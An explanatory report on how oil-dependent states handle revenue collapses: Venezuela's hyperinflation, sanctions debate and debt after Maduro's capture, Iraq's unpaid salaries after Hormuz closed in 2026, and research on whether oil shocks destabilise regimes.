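In the last row, the state prints nearly three times as much, in real terms, as it would need to if taxes arrived on time. If people hold 15 or less, the state can't pay its bills however fast it prints, because late taxes are then worth almost nothing and it needs to take more each month than all the money in the country is worth.

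By Krivoy's figures, prices rose faster than the monetary base every year from 2015 to 2017, so the base's real value fell by 81% over the three years. This suggests that Venezuelans were getting rid of bolivars much as the example predicts. The result depends on the price index. The central bank published no inflation figures for years, then in 2019 reported 863% for 2017, compared with Krivoy's 2,803%. By the central bank's index, the real monetary base did not shrink. But that index measured prices in an economy with widespread price controls and shortages, and the opposition-led National Assembly's estimate of 2,616% was close to Krivoy's.

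Monthly inflation reached 50%, the usual threshold for hyperinflation, in November 2017. By the end of that year, the minimum wage bought about a fifth of what it had bought three years earlier. Official inflation for 2018 was 130,060%, while the National Assembly estimated about 1,700,000%. In August 2018 the government ordered large companies to pay taxes in advance, at intervals as short as a week, to shorten the delay in collecting them.

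### Where the money went

Restuccia traced Venezuela's public finances from 1961 to 2016 with an accounting identity. What the government raises by borrowing or creating money equals its primary deficit (the deficit before interest), plus its transfers to the rest of the public sector, plus the real cost of its debt. That cost can be negative, because inflation may reduce the value of bolivar bonds by more than the interest paid on them. The table gives yearly averages as a percentage of GDP, and some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

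| | 1975–86 | 1987–2005 | 2006–16 | 1961–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domestic debt | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| New foreign debt | 3.4 | −1.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Money creation | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| **Total raised** | **5.7** | **−0.1** | **6.0** | **2.5** |
| Primary deficit | −0.4 | −0.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Transfers | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Real cost of debt | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.4 | −0.8 |

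The central government's primary balance averaged almost exactly zero over the whole period. Transfers, which Restuccia associates mostly with loss-making public enterprises, account for all of the financing needs. They were largest during the two oil booms. The government paid for them mainly by borrowing abroad in the first boom and by creating money in the second. From 2006 the central government also ran large primary deficits, so transfers explain the last decade less well than the earlier ones.

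Restuccia had no detailed accounts of the transfers and calculated them as a residual, the amount needed to balance the equation. The figure therefore also includes errors and losses on bonds sold at a discount. The government has not published detailed fiscal data since 2012, and the deficits for later years are estimates.

Restuccia also calculated that without any transfers, Venezuela would have had a savings fund worth more than 180% of GDP in 2016, close to Norway's. This assumes the government would have created just as much money without them. It would have had much less reason to, so the fund would probably have been smaller, though still very large.

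### Less oil, then default

Until 2015 Venezuela's main problem was the fall in oil prices. Its oil production then fell too, through its own doing. In 2016 the government prioritized paying bondholders over paying the contractors that drilled and serviced its oil wells. Many contractors reduced their work, and production fell by about 300,000 barrels a day. PDVSA's engineers were also leaving, since inflation had made their salaries nearly worthless. With less oil to sell, the country earned fewer dollars and had even less money to pay the contractors.

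In August 2017 the United States barred its citizens from making new loans to the Venezuelan government or PDVSA, apart from short-term credit. In early November Maduro announced that he would restructure the foreign debt, and within two weeks rating agencies declared a default. The American ban made an agreement with creditors much harder, because they normally exchange old bonds for new ones. But Krivoy notes that Venezuela had not sold new bonds for several years despite needing to, so the ban did not create its shortage of credit.

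That same month Maduro put Manuel Quevedo, a general with no oil industry experience, in charge of PDVSA, and the police arrested dozens of its managers. By the summer of 2018 output had fallen to 1.5 million barrels a day, less than half its 2008 peak.

### Bad policy, cheap oil or sanctions

Every oil exporter faced the fall in prices, so it cannot explain Venezuela's hyperinflation by itself. Inflation peaked at just over 40% in Angola, which also defended its currency for too long, and at just under 19% in Nigeria. The price fall does explain why Venezuela ran out of dollars when it did, because high prices had brought in enough money to postpone the consequences of its deficits.

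The dispute over sanctions is harder to settle. Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs argued in *Economic Sanctions as Collective Punishment* (2019) that the 2017 sanctions cut oil output sharply and contributed to more than 40,000 deaths in 2017–18. They based the oil estimate on a comparison with Colombia, where output had been falling at a similar pace but steadied after August 2017, while Venezuela's plunged. The table shows output in both countries relative to 2015 (2015 = 100), based on OPEC and Colombian government figures.

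| Oil output | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 100 | 91 | 81 | 57 | 34 | 21 |
| Colombia | 100 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 78 |

In *Don't Blame Washington for Venezuela's Oil Woes* (2019), Hausmann and Frank Muci replied that Colombia was a poor comparison because the two countries' oil output had moved together only briefly. Over the previous decade, Colombia's output had nearly doubled while Venezuela's fell. Hausmann and Muci also blamed the military takeover of PDVSA, which came only three months after the sanctions. Yearly or even monthly national figures can hardly separate the effects of the takeover from those of the sanctions. Colombia's experience does show that the oil price did not cause the sudden drop in Venezuela's output in 2018.

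The claim about deaths is weaker because it attributes a rise in mortality found in a household survey to sanctions, although hospitals had been running out of medicine for years. Dany Bahar and colleagues, in *Impact of the 2017 Sanctions on Venezuela* (2019), found that food and medicine imports had fallen and infant mortality had risen well before August 2017.

Francisco Rodríguez made a better comparison within Venezuela in *Sanctions and Oil Production* (2022). Among companies pumping oil in the Orinoco basin, output fell much further after August 2017 at those that had been getting foreign credit before the sanctions than at those that had not. All of them faced the same government, inflation and oil price, so this is good evidence that losing credit mattered. But the sample is small, and the companies with foreign credit may have differed in other ways, for example in how much they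 relied on foreign partners who now had political reasons to leave.

All these economists had some stake in the argument. Weisbrot's research centre had often defended Chávez's record. Hausmann represented Venezuela's opposition at the Inter-American Development Bank in 2019, and Rodríguez had advised a candidate who ran against Maduro in 2018.

The later sanctions were much harsher. In January 2019 the United States closed its market to PDVSA, which had been sending 39% of its oil shipments there. A year later it began punishing foreign companies that traded with PDVSA. The Economics Observatory reports that output fell from 1.5 million barrels a day before the first of these measures to 337,000 in June 2020. The starting figure matches what Venezuela told OPEC, but outside estimates were nearer 1.15 million, which would mean that more of the loss came before 2019. The pandemic also cut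 demand for oil in 2020, when Colombia's output fell by about a tenth. Venezuelan output later recovered to around 850,000 barrels a day under the same president, helped by an American licence that let Chevron expand in the country. That recovery is hard to explain if mismanagement was the only problem.

Venezuela's income per person fell about 73% from 2013 to 2020, and about 30 of those percentage points were lost by 2016, before the United States imposed any financial sanctions. Sanctions probably caused a substantial part of the remaining loss, but how much is uncertain because PDVSA was already failing and prices were already out of control. It is much clearer that sanctions were not the cause of hyperinflation. By the time they were imposed, the government had been creating money at an accelerating rate for years, had spent its savings during the boom, and was cutting imports of food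 and medicine to pay its debts.

### How Maduro outlasted the collapse

In December 2015 the opposition won two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. The Supreme Court, which Maduro's supporters controlled, blocked most of what the Assembly did. A referendum on removing Maduro never took place. More than 120 people died during protests in 2017, and in 2018 he won an election after the authorities had excluded his main rivals from it.

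Food shortages weakened Maduro but also gave him a way to control people. In 2016 the government began delivering boxes of subsidised food through local committees (CLAP) run by ruling-party supporters. Asia Times describes this as a militarized rationing system that traded food for political support. A family that could not afford rice at market prices risked losing its monthly box if a neighbour on the committee saw a family member at a protest.

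Army officers had much to lose by turning against Maduro. He put generals in charge of importing and distributing particular foods, and officers also ran ports, mines and, from 2017, the oil company. Some made fortunes by buying dollars at the official rate. In 2019 the United States and many other countries recognised the head of the National Assembly, Juan Guaidó, as president. When he called on the army to change sides that April, few soldiers did. Officers who switched would have lost their income from these arrangements and might have faced trial under a new government. Counterintelligence agents were also watching for plots.

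More than 7.7 million people left the country, about a quarter of the population. Many were at an age when they might have protested or organised an opposition. Those who found work abroad sent dollars home, which helped their relatives get by without a job or a useful pension. Emigration therefore relieved some of the pressure on the government, but it also removed many of the workers a recovery would need.

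In 2019 the government also stopped enforcing most price controls and let shops charge in dollars. It forced banks to keep most of their deposits at the central bank, which left them little to lend. By then hyperinflation had cut the real pay of teachers, nurses and pensioners to almost nothing, so the state needed to print far less money to pay them. Hyperinflation stopped around the end of 2021.

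After the July 2024 presidential election, the opposition published records from most polling stations showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by about two to one. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without releasing detailed results, and the army backed him.

### Debt and politics after Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked military sites around Caracas, captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Both pleaded not guilty. The United States had been building up its naval presence in the Caribbean since August 2025, and in December it had begun seizing tankers carrying Venezuelan oil. It accused Maduro of running a drug network, and President Donald Trump spoke openly about gaining access to the country's oil.

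Lost oil revenue was not the direct cause of Maduro's removal. By then, hyperinflation had been over for about four years, and oil output had risen well above its 2020 low. There was no revolt or army mutiny. Economic collapse may have left the country less able to defend itself, and it gave foreign governments another reason to treat Maduro as illegitimate, but he had stayed in power through its worst years. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the ruling party stayed in office.

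In November 2026 her government published its first full count of the public debt in years. The total was $237.5 billion at the end of 2025, or 242% of GDP, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026). *Venezuela outlines debt load ahead of restructuring* (Rocha, 2026) reported that some analysts thought this was exaggerated. The total includes $35 billion that PDVSA owes to other state bodies and to the central bank, which created money for the company for years. Without that $35 billion, the debt is about $202 billion, or 206% of GDP. But the count leaves out the debts of several other state companies, according to the campaign group Transparencia Venezuela, which Maracara cites. PDVSA owes another $32 billion to its suppliers and partners.

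The finance ministry expected net oil and gas revenue of $12.8 billion in 2026 and $18.4 billion in 2031, according to La República's *Venezuela calcula deuda total en US$237.500 millones en medio de reestructuración* (2026). At 5% interest, the full $237.5 billion debt would cost $11.9 billion a year, nearly all of the revenue expected in 2026. The government wants a single agreement covering its own debts and PDVSA's, and hopes to pump 2.9 million barrels a day by 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Plans Debt Restructuring as Burden Reaches $237.5 Billion* (2026). That would only return output to roughly its level at the start of the century.

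Venezuela also has to rebuild after earthquakes, according to *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* (Lopez, 2026). On 1 December Rodríguez told parliament that starting a debt restructuring could bring in loans of $10 billion to $17 billion for salaries, infrastructure and public services. She also said she would refuse to pay commercial debts that arose from corruption. The day before, an adviser to the opposition leader María Corina Machado had argued that an unelected government has no right to negotiate the debt.

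## Unpaid salaries in Iraq after oil exports stopped in 2026

Iraq lost 90% of its oil exports within two months in 2026, whereas Venezuela's finances broke down over several years. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf, closed to most shipping, so tankers could no longer reach Iraq's main ports. About 138 ships a day had used the strait before the war. In early June only 2 to 11 a day did, according to UN Iraq's *Agriculture and Food Security in Iraq* (2026). Iraq had shipped about 95% of its oil exports through Hormuz, and its government had got about 90% of its revenue from oil, according to Tabaqchali's *Iraqi Dinar's Devaluation* (2026). By early August many state employees had not received their July pay. By October Iraq was earning more from oil than before the war.

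### Exports and revenue month by month

When tankers stopped coming, Iraq's storage tanks filled up and the country had to cut oil production. Output fell from 4.14 million barrels a day to 1.49 million at its lowest, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw.

The table's figures for February, May and June are estimates by AUIS, the American University of Iraq in Sulaimani. The sales figures for March and April are from the Oil Ministry, as reported in Shafaq News' *Crude exports reach 9.88 million Iraqi barrels in April* (2026). Most of the later figures come from the journalist Ben Van Heuvelen's *Pricing discounts drive August oil export surge* (2026), *Iraqi oil revenues rebound to pre-war levels* (2026) and *Iraqi oil revenues hit two-year high on October export surge* (2026). Sales for July and August are rough estimates that assume each barrel earned between $60 (the low estimate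 for June) and $81 (the September figure).

| 2026 | Exports (million barrels a day) | Oil sales ($ billion) | Earned per barrel ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.5 | 6.8 | 69 |
| March | 0.6 | 1.95 | 105 |
| April | 0.33 | 1.09 | 110 |
| May | 0.29–0.33 | 0.9–1.0 | about 100 |
| June | 0.8–1.1 | 1.4–2.3 | 60–70 |
| July | 1.4–1.6 | 2.5–4.0 | assumed |
| August | 2.4 | 4.4–6.0 | assumed |
| September | 2.9 | 7.0 | 81 |
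| October | 3.5 | 8.6 | 79 |

Some accounts seem to put May's revenue at more than twice the figure in the table. Mahmoud's *Iraq struggles with July salary payments as oil revenue fails* reports that oil revenue had dropped to about $2.3 billion "in May and June", which is probably the total for both months rather than the figure for each. AUIS's estimates of $0.9 billion for May and $1.4 billion for June add up to the same amount, and Mahmoud's export figure of 32.1 million barrels roughly matches AUIS's total for the two months. May exports were about 10 million barrels at most, going by the daily rate in Shafaq News' *Iraq oil exports collapse to ~10% of pre-Iran war levels*, so earning $2.3 billion in May alone would have required a price of about $225 a barrel.

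June's revenue is less certain. The state oil marketer's data in Mohammed's *Iraq's June Oil Exports Rebound as Basra Terminal Shipments Triple* add up to about 33 million barrels for June. If that is right, the $2.3 billion could be revenue from June alone. Either way, May brought in about $1 billion.

The war also pushed up the oil price, but far too little to make up for Iraq's lost exports. In April Iraq earned 60% more per barrel than in February but sold 90% fewer barrels, so its revenue was 16% of February's (1.6 × 0.1). To earn February's revenue from April's exports, it would have needed almost $690 a barrel. The International Monetary Fund had put Iraq's break-even price at $84 for 2024, according to Arab News' *Iraq's budget deficit surges 346% as oil revenues slump* (2026), but that assumed normal exports.

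### The bill for salaries, pensions and welfare

Iraq spends about $6.5 billion a month on salaries, pensions and welfare, according to the Finance Ministry figure that Mahmoud cites. Rudaw gives a lower figure of 7.63 trillion dinars ($5.8 billion), and AUIS calculated an average of $5.5 billion for 2025. April's oil sales would have covered between a sixth and a fifth of this spending, depending on the estimate. Even February's sales had only just covered it.

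The government also had to pay for imported gas and electricity, the army, power subsidies and contractors. According to AUIS, it spent an average of 11.8 trillion dinars a month in 2025 and collected 10.3 trillion, so it was already running a deficit before the war. It had no budget law for 2026, and a rule let it spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

The next table is based on Finance Ministry accounts. The first-half totals are from *Iraq's First-Half Budget Deficit Reaches 22 Trillion Dinars* (Jangadost), and the nine-month totals are from Arab News. A trillion dinars was worth about $770 million at the official exchange rate at the time.

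| Trillion dinars a month | Revenue | Spending | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May, average | 6.7 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| June | 2.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| July–September, average | 5.6 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

Iraq ran a very large deficit in June even though oil exports had begun to recover. Tabaqchali explains that the government receives payment for oil roughly two months after exporting it. In March and April it was still collecting payment for oil shipped before the war, and in June its oil revenue came from April's exports.

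In the first nine months of 2026, oil revenue was 41.5 trillion dinars lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Abdulmalk (2026), in *أزمة مالية تلوح في العراق.. العجز يتجاوز 36 تريليون دينار*. Other revenue rose by 3.2 trillion, which offset 8% of the loss. Tabaqchali credits much of this rise to an automated customs system that Iraq had introduced at the end of 2025, before the war. Arab News reported that the deficit had grown by 346%, to 36.3 trillion, which implies a deficit of about 8.1 trillion a year earlier. Iraq therefore covered 28.1 trillion of the loss, or about two thirds, by running a larger deficit, and the remaining 10.2 trillion by spending less. Some of that lower spending was probably not a real saving, since a postponed bill can look like a spending cut in accounts that record only payments.

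Saudi Arabia had protected salaries in the 1980s by stopping construction, but Iraq had little left to stop. Investment was only 3.4 trillion dinars in those nine months, less than 4% of spending, and cancelling all of it would have reduced the deficit by less than a tenth. Public pay and welfare cost 66.7 trillion, more than the state's entire revenue of 52.8 trillion.

### How Baghdad kept paying

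The delay in oil payments gave the government about two months to prepare, and it used some of that time to look for other export routes. 964media reported that in March Baghdad ended a public dispute with the Kurdistan Regional Government and agreed to resume exports through the pipeline from Kirkuk in northern Iraq to the Turkish port of Ceyhan. On 31 March trucks also began carrying fuel oil through Syria, according to the Enabling Peace in Iraq Center, but this was expensive.

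The pipeline carried 4 to 7 million barrels a month during the crisis, by AUIS's count, compared with normal exports of about 100 million. It could have carried much more, but drone and missile attacks had closed many oil fields in the Kurdistan Region. In August Iraq and Turkey signed a one-year agreement for 750,000 barrels a day. Exports by this route averaged about 126,000 barrels a day that month, Rudaw reports. In September trucks began bringing crude from the south to fill the pipeline.

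The government raised most of the money by borrowing at home. It sold treasury bills, which are short-term debts, and its domestic debt rose from 90.5 trillion dinars at the end of 2025 to more than 100 trillion by June and 117.2 trillion by the end of September. The first and last figures are from the central bank, as reported by the Iraqi news agency وكالة نون الخبرية in *الدين الداخلي للعراق يتجاوز 117 تريليون دينار* (2026). The increase of 26.7 trillion equals about three quarters of the nine-month deficit. The rest probably came from cash the government already held and from other loans.

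Iraqi savers and private banks could not have lent this much so quickly. Iraqi law bars the central bank from lending to the government directly, so in earlier crises state-owned banks bought the treasury bills and sold them to the central bank, which paid with newly created dinars. UN Iraq reports that the government turned to central bank financing again. It cites the rating agency Fitch on reports that the central bank had printed about 25 trillion dinars by the spring. The central bank denied in June that it was printing money to deal with the crisis.

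Part of this dispute may be about terminology. If the central bank creates dinars to buy government debt from a state bank, that is monetary financing, whatever it calls the purchase. But the reported 25 trillion dinars is more than the deficit of 21.2 trillion for the first half of the year, so it may include replacing older debt, or it may be too high.

Iraq's central bank also had a large stock of dollars, which Venezuela's had lacked. When a teacher spent newly created dinars on imported goods, the importer could exchange them at the central bank for dollars at the official rate. The new dinars then left circulation, and the country's reserves fell. The printing was therefore using up reserves before it could raise prices much, and consumer price inflation was only 4.3% in April.

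The government also paid salaries about two weeks late in the middle of the year, according to Jangadost. In early August, Mahmoud reported that many employees were still waiting for their July pay and that the government owed contractors and farmers money too. A senior Finance Ministry official told him, "We will pay whenever we have cash."

Delaying salaries by two weeks frees about $3 billion only once, because the next month's salaries still come due a month later. To free more money, the government has to keep lengthening the delay. The ministry was considering paying salaries every 45 days. If each payment stayed the same, employees would get eight payments a year instead of twelve, a pay cut of a third.

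### Months of cover in Iraq and the Gulf

One way to measure a buffer is by how long it would last:

months of cover = savings the government can use ÷ monthly fiscal gap

Iraq's gap in June was 8.2 trillion dinars, or about $6.3 billion. It had no large savings fund, but its central bank held about $90 billion in reserves, enough to cover a gap of that size every month for 14 months if the government could use all of it. The central bank also needs dollars for imports, which Fitch estimates cost about $9 billion a month. If it kept enough for three months of imports, a common minimum, the remaining $63 billion would cover the gap for 10 months.

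Reserves fell by only about $8 billion between February and the end of May, partly because Iraq was still receiving payments for pre-war exports for much of that time. The small decline therefore doesn't show that reserves would have lasted for years.

The next table uses the same measure to compare Iraq with its neighbours. It shows how long each state could have kept spending at its usual rate with no revenue at all, although none of them lost all their revenue. The savings figures are approximate pre-war amounts, except for Iraq's.

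| | Savings counted | Amount ($ billion) | Spending a month ($ billion) | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | sovereign fund | 1,000 | 6.7 | about 150 |
| Qatar | sovereign fund | 525 | 5 | about 105 |
| Saudi Arabia | central bank reserves | 450 | 30 | 15 |
| Iraq | central bank reserves | 90 | 7.6 | 12 |
| Bahrain | central bank reserves | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Kuwait and Qatar ship their oil and gas through Hormuz and lost most of their exports, as Iraq did. But on paper, their savings could have covered their bills for more than eight years. Both could also borrow cheaply because lenders knew about those savings.

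Still, a government cannot always spend the money it owns. In August 2020 Kuwait's finance minister warned that the state might be unable to pay salaries after October, although its sovereign fund held more than $500 billion. The law reserved most of the fund for future generations, and parliament had refused to renew the government's authority to borrow. Kuwait restored that authority by decree in 2025. If Hormuz had closed five years earlier, Kuwait could have had a payroll crisis despite its fund.

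Bahrain lacked large savings and good credit. Its public debt was larger than its yearly output, so lenders charged it high interest rates. Its neighbours rescued it in 2018 by promising $10 billion, and their support may be worth more to Bahrain than its own reserves. But Kuwait, which helped fund that rescue, was itself losing exports in 2026.

Saudi Arabia had only slightly more cover than Iraq by this measure, but it needed much less because its East–West pipeline carries oil to the Red Sea port of Yanbu, which tankers can reach without passing through Hormuz. An exporter that loses 30% of its barrels earns as much as before if the price rises by 43%, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. A country that can still ship most of its oil may therefore come close to breaking even, or make money, in a crisis that leaves its neighbour unable to pay teachers. Saudi Arabia built the pipeline in the early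 1980s, when the Iran–Iraq war put tankers in the Gulf at risk, and for most of the time since then it could have exported its oil without the pipeline.

### Why late pay did not bring down the government

Iraq was between governments when the crisis began. It had held elections in November 2025, and the parties took until May to form a cabinet under Ali al-Zaidi. He took office when exports were near their lowest point, so he could plausibly blame the war and his predecessors for the crisis.

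AUIS argued that cutting salaries and pensions would almost certainly have caused widespread unrest, and the government had reason to think so. In 2019, mass protests over jobs, corruption and public services forced a prime minister to resign after security forces had killed hundreds of people. In December 2020, crowds in the Kurdistan Region burned party offices in protests over unpaid salaries, and several people died. The late salaries of 2026 do not appear to have led to protests on that scale, and al-Zaidi's government was still in office at the end of November. The finance minister asked to appear before parliament in August to explain the crisis.

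Food was probably one reason. Nearly every household in Iraq can get subsidised flour, rice and other basics through a public ration system, which the government kept running. Good rains had also improved the wheat harvest, and the state had about 14 months of grain in reserve, according to UN Iraq. People waiting for their pay could still eat, and the price of bread had not jumped. In Algeria in 1988 and Venezuela in 1989, price rises had come shortly before the riots.

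State employees also had good reason to expect their money eventually. People without a state salary had no such promise, and many lost income earlier. UN Iraq cites a survey from April and May in which about 85% of small and medium-sized businesses reported lower revenue, with an average fall of 36%. Average daily wages had dropped by 8%.

The crisis also made Iraq more dependent on other governments. Its officials had to ask Iran to let tankers with Iraqi oil pass through the strait, and Iran allowed only some of them. Al-Zaidi went to Washington and won President Trump's support for plans that included new pipelines through Turkey and Syria.

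### Recovery and devaluation

Exports rose by half between July and August, after Iraq began selling oil at very large discounts. Argus Media's *Iraq expands crude discounting as oil revenue falls* (2026) reported in mid-August that Iraq had approved a new mechanism for setting the discounts. According to MarineLink's *Low oil prices attract buyers to Iraq* (2026), buyers got $25 to $30 off each barrel loaded at Basra. Shipping and insurance cost them about $17 a barrel, so a trader could make roughly $10 a barrel for taking the risk. On the 70 million barrels that left Basra in August, that discount would have cost Iraq about $2 billion, but most of the oil might otherwise have stayed in the ground. Iran also gave some Iraqi tankers explicit permission to pass, which an analyst quoted by MarineLink said no other Gulf producer had received.

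The recovery continued after a tanker was hit in Iraqi waters in September. Sales that month matched the pre-war level, at just over $7 billion, because renewed fighting had raised world prices enough to offset the discounts and lower export volumes. October's $8.6 billion was the most since July 2024, according to the monthly figures in Musings on Iraq's *iraqs oil revenues continue to drop* (2026). *Iraq Oil Revenues hit $8.8bn in October* (Lee, 2026) reports that the oil minister put October's total at $8.8 billion.

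Salaries recovered more slowly than exports because Iraq was paid for its oil two months after selling it. On 23 September Ikhlas al-Dulaimi, a member of parliament's finance committee, said that salaries were secure, citing higher exports and the central bank's reserves (وكالة انباء عراقيون, *عجزٌ بـ65 تريليوناً.. موازنة 2027 على طاولة البرلمان منتصف تشرين الأول*, 2026). Her assurance does not establish that everyone had received their overdue pay. The money from October's sales was due around December and should cover a month of spending at the summer's rate.

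On 7 October the government devalued the dinar from 1,300 to 1,500 to the dollar. *Iraq devalues currency as 2027 budget highlights fiscal squeeze* (Van Heuvelen, 2026) described the devaluation as a way to trim the payroll, but one that risked a political backlash. Each dollar of oil revenue now brought in 200 more dinars, or an extra 1.7 trillion dinars on October's sales. In April, when Iraq sold only $1.09 billion of oil, the same devaluation would have raised about 0.2 trillion dinars. That would have done almost nothing for the budget, and imports would have become more expensive at the height of the crisis.

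The devaluation cut the value of a million-dinar salary by 13% at the official rate, from $769 to $667. But *Iraq devalued its currency as the Iran war squeezes its oil exports* (Abdul-Hassan, 2026) reports that many people already bought dollars from exchange shops, where the rate had passed 1,600 dinars to the dollar before the announcement and rose above 1,700 after it. At those rates the loss was about 6%. Traders with foreign debts were hit harder. Ali al-Bahadili, who sells Chinese clothes in Baghdad, told Abdul-Hassan that his customers owed him money in dinars, while he owed his suppliers in dollars.

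Within three weeks of the devaluation, the government had drafted a 2027 budget of 217.2 trillion dinars, the largest in Iraq's history and about 50% more than the country spent in 2025. Mahmoud (2026), in *Iraq's biggest ever budget for 2027 built for boom times*, reports that the draft included more state jobs and a request for an IMF bailout. Parliament's finance committee had expected a deficit of around 65 trillion dinars. If that estimate holds and other revenue stays at its 2026 rate, oil will have to bring in about $7.5 billion a month, compared with an average of $6.8 billion in 2025, when the strait was open all year.

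## How often revenue collapses bring governments down

Iraq's government survived losing 90% of its oil exports, while the Soviet Union broke up after losing a far smaller share of its revenue. Individual cases cannot show which outcome is more common, because researchers pay the most attention to those that end in riots or revolution. In *Pathways to instability*, Vlaskamp (2025) examined 29 oil-rich countries during the 1980s price slump, regardless of how they fared afterwards. He judged that lower oil income had contributed to serious instability, such as coup attempts or violent protests, in 11 of them. The other 18 either had no major upheaval or had one with other causes, such as Peru's civil war.

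Algeria, Mexico, Nigeria, Venezuela and the Soviet Union were among the 11. Malaysia, Oman and Libya went through the same slump without major instability and get far less attention.

Leaders also did not always lose power when their countries became unstable. By the end of 1993, leaders had lost office before finishing a term, or at an election, in seven of the 11 countries: Algeria, Congo, Nigeria, the Soviet Union, Tunisia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela. In Algeria, Nigeria and Tunisia the army or the ruling party stayed in control, and Trinidad and Venezuela changed leaders but remained democracies. The regime itself fell only in the Soviet Union and Congo, and Congo's Denis Sassou-Nguesso regained the presidency by force later in the decade.

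### Which exporters became unstable

Vlaskamp used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts countries by yes-or-no conditions and looks for combinations that go with an outcome. He found that countries that depended heavily on oil but earned less than $2,000 per person from it a year tended to become unstable if they also had one of three political features: rulers who bought loyalty with jobs and favours, relatively generous public services, or political freedom. These combinations covered all of the 11 unstable countries except Gabon.

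The economic condition alone separates the unstable countries from the stable ones surprisingly well. According to Vlaskamp's list, 18 of the 29 countries met it, and 11 of those became unstable. The 11 countries that didn't meet it all stayed stable, including rich exporters such as Kuwait and less dependent ones such as China. If instability had occurred at random, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand times.

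But Vlaskamp counted instability only when he could connect it to oil, which is easier to do in a country that depends on oil. He also chose his cut-off for loyalty-buying after seeing that four of the five countries above it had become unstable. And he didn't compare these countries with countries without oil, where many governments also fell around 1990 as the Cold War ended and foreign patrons withdrew support. Some of the seven leaders would probably have lost office anyway.

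### Regimes through booms and busts

In *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*, Benjamin Smith (2004) used a much larger sample, with yearly data on 107 developing countries, to estimate whether oil wealth changed the odds that a regime would fail. Regimes with more oil lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after he accounted for how repressive they were. In the most oil-dependent states, protests increased during the oil bust, but regimes were no more likely to fail.

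Hlavac, in *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, questioned how Smith dealt with reverse causality, since a weak economy can lead to conflict but conflict can also damage an economy. He also criticised Smith's use of the Polity index, which scores how democratic a country's institutions are. A coup that replaces one general with another may barely change that score, even though the first general has lost power.

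*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) uses a measure that does count the replacement of one autocratic regime by another. It found that higher oil income protected autocracies from rival autocratic groups but did not make democracy less likely. If the effect also works in reverse, losing oil income would make a regime more vulnerable to rival autocratic groups, such as its own generals, but would not make democracy more likely. But the finding concerns oil income in general, not sudden losses.

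### Price shocks, coups and civil war

A country can lose export income because a war has already begun, which makes it hard to tell whether the loss caused the war. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, used changes in world prices instead, since most exporters have little influence over them. Their data cover 65 commodities and 118 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East from 1957 to 2007. They measured each shock as:

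price shock = change in the log of export prices × (commodity exports ÷ GDP)

If the oil price halves, its natural log falls by 0.69. The shock is then −0.35 for a country whose oil exports equal half of GDP, and −0.035 for one whose oil exports equal 5% of GDP.

Bazzi and Blattman found no effect of price shocks on the start of new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and hit countries at high risk of war. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly, though the evidence was weak. In their 2011 working paper, they also found little evidence that price shocks caused coups, and they warned that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had probably distorted earlier research.

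Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. Bazzi and Blattman had updated each commodity's weight in a country's price index as its exports changed, which can create a price shock when no price has moved. Suppose oil costs twice as much as in the base year and coffee's price has not changed since then. If oil's weight rises from 40% to 60%, the index rises by 15%. Exports can also shift for political reasons, such as investors expecting trouble, so the index reflects more than world prices.

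Ciccone kept the weights fixed. His estimates for sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2007 imply that when a country's export prices halved over three years, the chance of a civil war starting that year rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The effect came mostly from farm, forest and fish products. For a country exporting only fuels, metals and other minerals, the estimated rise is about 3 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of more than 7. That range includes both no effect and a large one, so the estimate doesn't show that oil price falls are harmless.

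Studies that average across countries can also miss effects that run in opposite directions. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (Nordvik, 2019) found that rising oil prices made coups more likely in countries that produced mostly on land and less likely in those that produced mostly at sea. A likely reason is that governments build large armies to guard oil fields on land, and those armies can turn on them. *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) found the same contrast for armed conflict in 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. If price falls have the reverse effect, they would make coups less likely in onshore producers and more likely in offshore ones, and a study that pools the two groups could find no overall effect.

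### Oil wealth and democracy

Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps countries from becoming democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2008), an early draft of an article published in 2011, compared countries with themselves over time and found no sign that it does. The 2011 article used data going back to 1800. Only eight of the 53 resource-dependent countries it examined seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose.

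Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of Haber and Menaldo's two centuries of data provided little evidence about oil-funded governments. Only a few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and foreign companies kept most of the rent until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo's sample of 53 countries also had no control group. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after 1980, but autocracies without oil became democracies at more than twice their rate.

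Andersen and Ross then reran Haber and Menaldo's statistical model on 163 countries, allowing oil's effect to change around 1980, and found that oil had held back democracy since then. The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. In another version of the model, an extra $2,618 of yearly oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change was set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it was set at 1984.

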